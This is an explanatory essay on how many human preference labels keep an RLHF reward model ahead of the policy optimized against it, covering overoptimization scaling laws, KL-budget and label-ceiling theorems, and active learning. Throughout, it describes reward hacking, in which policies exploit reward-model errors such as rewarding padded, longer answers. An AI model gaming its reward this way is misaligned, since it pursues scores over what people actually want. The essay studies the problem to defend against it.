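# How many human labels does it take to keep a reward model ahead of its optimizer?

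## What does it mean for a reward model to stay ahead of its optimizer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores each action, and somebody has to write it. This is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a rule for "give a helpful answer". RLHF replaces the written rule with a statistical model of human preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Researchers have since applied it to robotics, games, image generation and, above all, the large language models behind chat assistants.

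A reward model only approximates human preferences, so a system trained hard against it will drift towards outputs that score well, including some that people would dislike if they saw them. People can judge those outputs too, and developers can then refit the reward model. The number of judgements this takes depends on what counts as success and on how labelling, refitting and training are combined.

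### From a comparison to a policy

The basic unit of data is a label, which a person creates by reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which someone asked several chatbots who the South African president was. One gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose the second reply. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the reply's accuracy, caution or greater length.

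To get from labels to scores, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a person choosing y over another response y′ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and no number of labels can determine the absolute level of the scores.

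The reward model is a network that computes r(y). Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its weights so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* with 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels were noisy, and even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

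The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. No person takes part in this loop, which makes RLHF affordable but also risky. Developers can then collect labels on the new policy's responses and repeat the whole cycle.

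### How far the policy can move

The policy starts as a copy of an existing model, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far training has moved it from that starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the current one, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, if π produced only responses that together had a probability of one tenth under π₀, and produced each of them ten times as often as π₀ did, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

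Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from the initial model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from that model, partly to keep the policy's output varied and partly to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. A fixed ceiling serves the same purpose and is easier to reason about. With a KL budget of K nats, the divergence can't exceed K.

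There is a simpler optimizer that involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this is strictly an upper bound. If the model has only two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For long free-form text, where the same response hardly ever comes up twice, the formula is close to exact.

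Best-of-n sampling takes roughly exp(K + 1) samples per prompt to reach a KL of K nats, so ten nats would need about 60,000 responses to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and one of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained reached a KL of 250.

### A small exploit

Suppose people compare answers of 50 to 200 words, and longer answers in this range really are better because they explain more. Each extra 100 words adds one point of true reward, the quality the labels are meant to measure. A reward model that gives every answer one point per 100 words, whatever its length, fits these labels perfectly.

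Now suppose that any text past 200 words is padding, and every 100 words of it lowers the true reward by one point. A 400-word answer then has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 4. From the reward model's scores, the formula predicts that 88% of people will choose the 400-word answer over a 200-word one, when in fact 88% would choose the shorter answer. The 400-word answer is an exploit, a response that the reward model scores well above its true reward.

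Whether it does any harm depends on the optimizer. Say the starting policy writes a 400-word answer once in a thousand tries and otherwise spreads its answers evenly between 50 and 200 words. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL bound (nats) | Reward-model score | True reward | Prompts that get a 400-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1% |
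| 100 | 3.62 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.26 | 0.73 | 63% |

The reward-model score rises throughout the table, but the true reward peaks at around n = 27 and falls well below its starting value by n = 1,000. Overoptimization is the stage where the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Some real numbers are worse than the made-up ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a reward model fitted to human labels from WebGPT, a question-answering project. Labelers preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, they could attribute only 2% of the gain in score to anything other than length. That figure is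 shaky because few answers from the two models were of similar length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the figure was still only 15%.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-4B against a reward model released in 2025. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark, its answers doubled in length but its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Whether the policy had improved therefore depended on which benchmark stood in for the true reward.

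### Three meanings of "ahead"

"Ahead" can mean that the true reward has not yet begun to fall. This is a modest standard, since the reward model can be wrong about a great deal as long as a bit more optimization still does some good on average. Whether a reward model meets it also depends on the optimizer. The length model above is ahead of best-of-10 but far behind best-of-1,000. Stiennon and colleagues saw the true reward begin to fall in practice when they asked people to judge summaries from increasingly optimized policies.

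"Ahead" can also mean that the reward model is accurate on the current policy's responses. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, does not establish this, because those comparisons came from an earlier policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference in prediction quality between the labeled responses and the optimized policy's responses.

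More labels on the starting policy's responses may not close the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument for a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. Such a model must have errors somewhere, and fitting it to the starting policy's responses puts them where those responses are rare. This happens in the length example if the reward model can only fit a straight line. Even with unlimited labels from the starting policy, 999 answers in every thousand favour an upward slope, and the remaining one barely changes it. A more flexible model could learn the bend at 200 words, but only from the one comparison in 500 that includes a 400-word answer. Fresh labels on the current policy's output avoid this problem, but they have to be collected again whenever the policy changes.

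In the most demanding sense, a reward model stays ahead if no exploit remains within the policy's reach. The limit on reach is necessary because almost no proxy reward is safe against every possible policy. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. If the policy may be any probability distribution over behaviours, an unhackable proxy must either be constant, and so useless, or match the true reward up to scale, a requirement that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true rewards always exist when the set of policies is finite. A KL budget restricts the policy differently but serves a similar purpose, since it rules out most of the places where an exploit could do damage.

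A reward model can still have exploits after the known ones are removed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Neither happened in the runs without the penalty. The penalty was written by hand, so this result does not show that adding new labels would fail in the same way. But the researchers also proved more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real fix from one that has moved the problem somewhere else, even if the tester knows the true reward.

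The three standards lead to different conclusions even in the toy example. At n = 10, the true reward is still rising and the reward model is right about 99 of every 100 answers it selects, but the remaining one is an exploit. If the exploit only adds padding, this matters little. If it were dangerous medical advice, one in a hundred would be far too many, and only the strictest standard would be adequate.

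### Why the number matters

Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind WebGPT, asked a broader version of the question in a 2022 post, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* He used "alignment data" to mean any data that teach a model to behave as people intend, and labels for a reward model are the main current example. If a small number of items is enough, many people can check each one, and the public could even have a say in individual items. If a large number is needed, developers have to delegate the work, which requires training materials, quality control and some defence against people who insert errors on purpose. One reader pointed to Google, which employs thousands of professional raters to judge search results and trains them on a 200-page handbook. Hilton thought that ordinary mistakes in such an operation could cause a catastrophic failure, even if the method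 were perfect in theory.

He saw several reasons to expect the number of labels to shrink. Larger models learn more from each example, especially after pretraining. Quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training. And once a model understands what people want, getting it to aim for that should take very little information, perhaps no more than a short instruction.

On the other side, he noted that a reward signal carries little information per sample, so a system learning a simple video game from scratch needs tens or hundreds of millions of samples. This is a weaker argument for needing many labels than it seems, because a reward model exists to turn thousands of human judgements into as many scores as training requires. His other reasons are stronger. As models take on harder and more specialized work, there is more to specify. And a model that has learned exactly how people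 will evaluate it may be better able to game the evaluation, so developers may prefer to supervise specific tasks directly, which takes more data.

In the comments, one reader wanted to keep human feedback under a few hundred hours in total, so that nobody would be tempted to skip it because of the cost. Hilton replied that RLHF projects were already using thousands of hours. He thought developers would pay more than 1% of total training costs for alignment, enough for well over a hundred times as much data if it proved necessary. The summarization project's roughly 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours, or a few minutes each. At that rate, a few hundred hours would yield several thousand labels. A hundred times the project's data would be about 6.5 million labels.

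Another reader raised a problem that no hourly budget solves. Many models fit any given set of training data equally well, and some of them will behave badly on everything the data left out. One label showing that a 400-word answer is worse than a 200-word one is equally consistent with a general rule against padding and a dislike of that one answer. A reward model that learned only the dislike would need another label for each new padded answer.

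## How far can a policy be pushed against a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels?

The simplest way to run RLHF is to collect all the labels, fit the reward model once, and then optimize the policy against it without collecting more. The true reward rises to a peak before overoptimization sets in. That peak is the most a developer can get from those labels by this method, so the important question is how it grows with the number of labels.

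Locating the peak with human judges is expensive because every point on the curve needs many fresh judgements. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a cheaper method to detect the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model not used to train the policy gave lower scores than the other. The policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the labels. Bai and colleagues pointed out that this method misses any error the two reward models share.

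### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a simulated labeller. This was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and they treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against them, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Because the simulated labeller could score any number of responses, they could measure how the true reward changed throughout optimization.

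They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. That formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried made worse predictions further out.

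The best-of-n law passed a fairly demanding test. The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

For the true reward to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, as with the 400-word answers in the length example. Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any increase in the score is then real, however hard the optimizer pushes, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues thought that systematic errors were mostly responsible for the β term.

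The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers tried only these two sizes. The optimization method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning reached the same gain at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods.

### New labels and repeated labels

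Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the labeller's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger reward models needed nearly as many labels as the small ones to reach the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the researchers warned that the result might be an artifact of their setup.

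A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the researchers trained some reward models on 2,000 labels for four passes and others on 8,000 labels for one pass, which takes the same number of steps. On held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 labels, 0.684 after four passes over the same labels, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 labels. Repeating the labels did not change the true reward after optimization, while using four times as many labels raised it substantially. The reward models had lacked information about the labeller's preferences that extra training on the same labels could not provide.

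More labels led to a higher true reward and less overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula for the size of the effect. By contrast, α and β followed smooth, roughly logarithmic trends as reward models got larger. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss.

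Newer results make it harder to rely on held-out performance. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a simulated labeller to compare about 21,800 pairs of short stories and trained two kinds of reward model on its labels. Both kinds wrote a verdict on which of two stories was better, but one reasoned at length first and the other answered immediately. The reasoning models agreed with the labeller more often on held-out pairs at every size, but they usually produced worse policies.

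With reward models of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning model peaked at an Elo rating of 803 in the labeller's comparisons and then fell to 501. A policy trained for just as long against an off-the-shelf model, which had seen none of the labels, finished at 542. The policy trained against the model that answered immediately peaked at 961. The reasoning model and the immediate-answer model were also trained with different algorithms, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the same set of labels supported very different amounts of optimization depending on how the researchers used it. A general law for labels therefore has to describe the best result that any method could get from them.

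### Two ceilings on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a law of this kind for a simplified version of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is admissible as an answer with probability p. Before the prompt arrives, someone picks M pairs of responses, without knowing anything about their rewards, and gets a label for each pair. The policy then receives the prompt and chooses an admissible response.

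The policy may use the labels in any way at all, so the result covers every reward model and every training method. The starting policy ignores rewards and therefore earns μ on average. If Δ is the average gain over μ, and the policy has a KL budget of K nats, then

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where the logarithm is natural. This amounts to two ceilings, and the lower one applies. The KL ceiling, σ√(2K), limits what a policy can gain by moving K nats even if it has perfect knowledge of the rewards. The label ceiling, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), limits what it can gain from M labels even if it can move as far as it likes. Each has a short proof.

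**The KL ceiling.** The proof starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under that second distribution. Here the two distributions come from the optimized policy and the starting policy, and f is t(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), by the usual formula for a normal distribution. The inequality then becomes

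tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

Bai and colleagues had already seen reward-model scores rise roughly linearly with √KL during training, and guessed that this relationship might be an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

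*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) then derived the exact gain of the best possible policy. It equals the strength of the KL penalty times the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and optimized policies in both directions. When rewards are normally distributed, both divergences equal K and the formula simplifies to σ√(2K), so a policy can reach the KL ceiling. For other distributions, the limit may be lower. In experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the exact limit, but the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short.

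A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled response gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is how far the best response that is both labelled and admissible exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

To limit Z, Aouad and colleagues replace a maximum with a sum. The value of exp(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over all labelled and admissible responses, where Rᵢ is the reward of response i. There are at most 2pM of these responses on average, and each adds exp(t²σ²/2) on average. The average of exp(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average is never greater than the average of the exponentials, so exp(tΔ) obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms gives

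tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

which is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same choice of t then gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This argument overstates how much the labels reveal. It assumes they give every reward exactly, so that the policy can pick the best labelled response, but noisy comparisons cannot give exact rewards.

The label ceiling rises slowly. If every labelled response could answer every prompt (p = 1), a thousand labels allow a gain of at most about 3.9σ, and a million allow about 5.4σ. The roughly 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project would allow 4.9σ, and a hundred times as many would allow 5.7σ. A smaller p lowers these figures. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, a thousand labels allow at most 2.5σ.

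### How many labels a KL budget can use

A policy can make full use of a budget of K nats only if the label ceiling is at least as high as the KL ceiling. This requires log(1 + 2pM) ≥ K, which rearranges to

M ≥ (e^K − 1)/(2p)

or about e^K/(2p) once K is more than a few nats. Every extra nat multiplies the number of labels by 2.7. The table below gives the figures for p = 1, and its last column gives the number of labels at which Aouad and colleagues could show that a policy gets close to the KL ceiling.

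| KL budget K (nats) | KL ceiling on the gain | Labels needed, at minimum | Labels known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2σ | 74 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 11,000 | 240 million |
| 15 | 5.5σ | 1.6 million | 5 trillion |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 240 million | 10¹⁷ |

The last column comes from a scheme that labels every pair in a set of √(2M) responses to produce a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the best one, much like best-of-n. Noisy labels also work if responses are ranked by the share of comparisons they win. Ranking m responses this way takes about m²/2 labels, so the scheme needs roughly e^(2K)/(2p²) labels. The gain approaches the KL ceiling only as K becomes large, and for small K it is guaranteed only up to a constant factor. The true requirement is somewhere between the two columns and is exponential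 in K either way.

These figures need careful interpretation when the optimizer is reinforcement learning, because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to reward, such as its choice of wording, and all of them add to the KL divergence. One of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained reached 250 nats. Using all 250 to improve the true reward would take more than 10¹⁰⁸ labels, far more than the project needed. The theorem implies that most of those nats could not have contributed to the true reward.

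The theorem also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. The proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. A response with no label scores μ, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward it, and the true reward stays flat as the KL budget grows. Real reward models sometimes overrate unfamiliar responses, which makes exploits possible.

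In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed the fall itself, and their result gives a similar count without assuming that rewards are independent. They proved that the worst-case gap between best-of-n and a good policy is of order √(n · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's squared error averaged over the starting policy's responses. The gap therefore grows with n.

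The length example shows how this can happen. Only one response in a thousand was an exploit, but best-of-1,000 still returned one for 63% of prompts. If a reward model overrates one response in every n by a full point and is right about all the others, its average squared error is 1/n. Keeping the loss below a fixed level therefore requires squared error to shrink in proportion to 1/n. In many standard statistical problems, squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M. If that holds here, M has to grow in proportion to n, which is roughly e^(K+1).

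This is a worst case, and a reward model's errors need not fall on the responses the optimizer finds. Huang and colleagues also designed a sampler that limits how much more often it returns any response than the starting policy would, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. A developer with too few labels can therefore avoid the collapse, but even the best possible method has a worst-case loss that depends on the reward model's error.

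### Testing the label ceiling

Aouad and colleagues ran an updated version of Gao's experiment to see whether real reward models follow the predicted curve. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated labeller and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The prompts came from a public collection of questions that people had asked chatbots. They used up to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000.

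They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gain in true reward at any n. They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks, using four choices of f. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for. Its last column uses an idealized form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-n.

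| f(M) | 0.6B reward model, best-of-n | 4B reward model, idealized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.963 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.721 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.476 |

The results clearly favour some kind of logarithmic growth, with the peak in this setup rising more slowly than even the square root of the number of labels. The curve also seems smooth from 600 labels upwards, so the 2,000-label threshold may have been specific to the older models.

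The evidence for √log M specifically is much weaker. For the smallest reward model, log M fits almost as well, and it fits slightly better (0.954 against 0.951) when the simulated labeller makes random errors that change about a third of the labels. Statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger reward models with noise-free labels. But between 600 and 300,000 labels the two functions are almost linearly related, and each accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the other. Telling them apart reliably would require a much wider range of M.

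The researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and a developer who collected more labels on the same prompts might see a smaller improvement.

A more basic difference between the theorem and the experiment is how labels help. In the theorem, a label is useful only if the labelled response can answer the new prompt. In the experiment, all 128 test prompts were new, so the reward model had no labels for any of the responses it was choosing between. All the gain came from general patterns it had learned from other prompts. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well labels generalize across prompts, but they did not estimate its value. So the experiment supports the shape of the curve but does not show that the theorem explains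 it.

The rewards were also not quite normally distributed. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side. This matters less than the other differences, because the KL ceiling requires only that the tails be no heavier than a normal distribution's.

All of these labels came from a model. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as still to be tested, and people could disagree with one another in ways that a single simulated labeller does not. *WorldPM* (2025) provides some evidence from human data on a larger scale, although it concerns accuracy and not the true reward after optimization. Its preference models were trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. As the data grew, they kept getting better at spotting deceptive features in responses but showed no trend on subjective preferences from small groups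 of raters.

### What the exponential depends on

The theorem's most important assumption is that rewards are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any other. This is the extreme case of the padded-answer worry. Each good response has to be found separately, so a policy with a budget of K nats can choose the best of roughly e^K responses only if somebody has labelled about that many.

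Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, made the same assumption in a related model. They asked how much information about people's preferences a reward function must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They derived a minimum number of bits, which is also a minimum number of labels because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit. The minimum grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the reward function then has to identify many safe alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest the minimum could be millions or billions of terabytes.

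Marklund and colleagues name independence as a limitation of the result and also give a version in which labels carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Their result for weaker agents is more hopeful. However little information the reward function contains, some choice of reward function and optimization limit does better than an agent with no information, provided that the agent's default options are not all equally good. Aouad and colleagues make a similar but more concrete recommendation to let K grow in line with log(pM), which is about 11 nats for 65,000 labels and p = 1.

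The theorem also assumes that all the pairs are chosen in advance. It therefore doesn't cover collecting fresh labels as the policy changes, which Gao and colleagues calculated would raise the final true reward, or using early labels to decide which pairs to compare next. A knockout tournament, for example, can find the best of m responses with m − 1 reliable labels, far fewer than the about m²/2 needed to compare every pair.

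As long as rewards are independent, though, choosing pairs in this way does not seem to remove the exponential label requirement. The labels collected so far contain no information about responses not yet compared, and M labels still involve at most 2M responses, so the argument for the label ceiling still holds. A clever choice of pairs could lower the requirement from e^(2K)/2 towards e^K/2 when p = 1, but going below that would require labels that carry information about more than the two responses being compared.

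## How many labels can a learner save in principle by choosing its own questions?

Active learning, which learning theorists have studied since the 1990s, lets a learner choose which examples people label and use each answer to choose the next example. A passive learner gets labels on examples drawn at random. The theory counts labels but not unlabelled examples, which suits RLHF because generating responses with a language model costs far less than having people judge them.

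Choosing comparisons adaptively can't save many labels when rewards are independent. Active learning theory assumes instead that the correct labels follow some rule from a known class, such as "every answer over a certain length is padded". One label can then determine the labels of many other examples, and how many labels a learner can save depends on the class.

### Searching for a cutoff and searching for an exploit

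Suppose answers past some length are padded, and the learner has to estimate the cutoff. People can always tell whether an answer is padded. The learner's rule may be wrong about at most one answer in a thousand, an error rate ε of 0.001.

Random labels show only that the cutoff lies between the longest answer people called fine and the shortest one they called padded. Shrinking that gap to a thousandth of all answers requires labels on answers very close to the cutoff. A random answer is that close only about once in a thousand tries, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

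An active learner can collect 1,000 unlabelled answers, sort them by length and ask about the middle one. If it is fine, so are all the shorter ones, and the search continues among the longer ones. Each label halves the number of undecided answers, so about 10 labels are enough. For an error rate of one in a million, this binary search needs about 20 labels, while random labelling needs about a million. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents this as the canonical example of an exponential saving, in which reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with passive learning and log(1/ε) with active learning.

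*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that a small change to the rule removes the saving. Suppose that the bad answers are those whose lengths fall in one short, unknown interval. Sort all answers by length into 1,000 bands of equal size, at most one of which is bad. A label on a good answer clears only its own band. Whatever order it asks in, the learner must ask about roughly 500 bands to have an even chance of finding the bad one, and may have to ask about nearly all 1,000 to be certain.

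The only hard part is finding the first bad answer. After that, binary search locates the two ends of the interval with about 10 labels each. If the interval covered 10% of answers, finding a bad one would take about 10 random labels, and the whole task would take about 30.

A band of bad answers can be worth finding even if it contains only 0.1% of all answers, because an optimizer can select those answers, as best-of-1,000 did in the length example. Ignoring the band would be reasonable if answers arrived at random, since a rule that calls every answer good is right 99.9% of the time.

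### How the class of rules limits the saving

In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a strategy that extends binary search to any class of rules. The learner tracks its version space, the set of all rules in the class that fit every label so far. It asks only about examples in the region of disagreement, where at least two of those rules give different answers. If people have called a 200-word answer fine and a 260-word answer padded, the version space contains the cutoffs between those lengths, and only answers between 200 and 260 words long are worth asking about.

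This saves labels only if the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules get more accurate. Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient θ in 2007 to measure how well it does so. Take all the rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of examples, and let D(r) be the fraction of examples on which any two of them disagree. Then

θ = the largest value of D(r)/r for any r above ε

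For a cutoff, these rules can move the boundary by at most r in either direction, so D(r) = 2r and θ = 2. For intervals, θ is much larger when no answer is bad. Every interval that covers at most a fraction r of answers is then within r of the truth. Such intervals can lie anywhere, so every answer falls inside some of them and outside others. D(r) is therefore 1 however small r gets, and θ reaches its maximum of 1/ε, or 1,000 in this example.

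For error-free labels, Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give the number of labels this kind of strategy needs as order

θ · d · log(1/ε)

apart from further logarithmic factors. Here d is not the distance from the starting policy but the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of examples on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of labels. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1 and intervals have a VC dimension of 2. For a linear rule with no constant term, it equals the number of weights.

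All three factors follow from a short argument. Suppose every rule left in the version space is wrong on at most a fraction r of examples. The region of disagreement then covers at most θr of them. To halve the error to r/2, the learner needs a rule that is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the examples inside the region. Reaching error e by labeling random examples from the region takes about d/e labels, so the halving takes about 2θd. Reducing the error from 1 to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, each needing about the same number of labels. Passive learning needs about d/ε labels, so active learning has a clear advantage only when θ is much smaller than 1/ε.

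*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the same quantities to analyze reward learning. Linear rules are especially relevant because a reward model usually ends in a linear layer. The most encouraging result Dasgupta cites is for linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Active learning then needs on the order of d·log(d/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for passive learning. With 1,000 features (d) and an error rate of 0.001 (ε), that is about 14,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants.

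Comparisons satisfy the condition about the origin, because swapping the two responses reverses both the features and the label, but their features may not be evenly spread. Dasgupta gives an example with inputs on a single circle in which rules through the origin still need order 1/ε labels. Adding a very small fraction of inputs from a second circle, which the difficult rules cut exactly in half, reduces the total to order log(1/ε). Binary search is easy on the second circle, and it shows where on the first circle to look for the rare label. However, the learner may have to look through an enormous number of unlabelled examples to find inputs from the second circle. Responses that a policy hardly ever writes can therefore be the most useful ones to label.

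### When choosing cannot help

The value of θ depends on the true rule and on the distribution of examples, and the learner controls neither. Hanneke and Yang therefore looked for a measure that depends only on the class. Their star number s is the size of the largest set of examples for which the class contains a base rule and, for each example in the set, another rule that disagrees with the base rule on that example and no other in the set. If the base rule is true, labeling an example in the set rules out only one of these other rules.

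The short interval fits this description because the base rule labels every answer good and each alternative labels just one answer bad. Since this works for any number of answers, intervals have an infinite star number. Cutoffs have a star number of only 2, because moving a cutoff past a distant example also moves it past all the nearer ones. If intervals must cover at least a tenth of the segment containing all the examples, their star number is between 20 and 22. A related measure, the eluder dimension, applies the same idea to examples that arrive in sequence.

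Hanneke and Yang proved that the largest possible value of θ, over all true rules and all distributions, is the smaller of the star number s and 1/ε. With error-free labels, the number of labels needed grows only as log(1/ε) if s is finite. If s is infinite, active learning needs at least order 1/ε labels in the worst case, much like passive learning. The star number is infinite for linear rules in two or more dimensions and for any reward model flexible enough to reproduce them.

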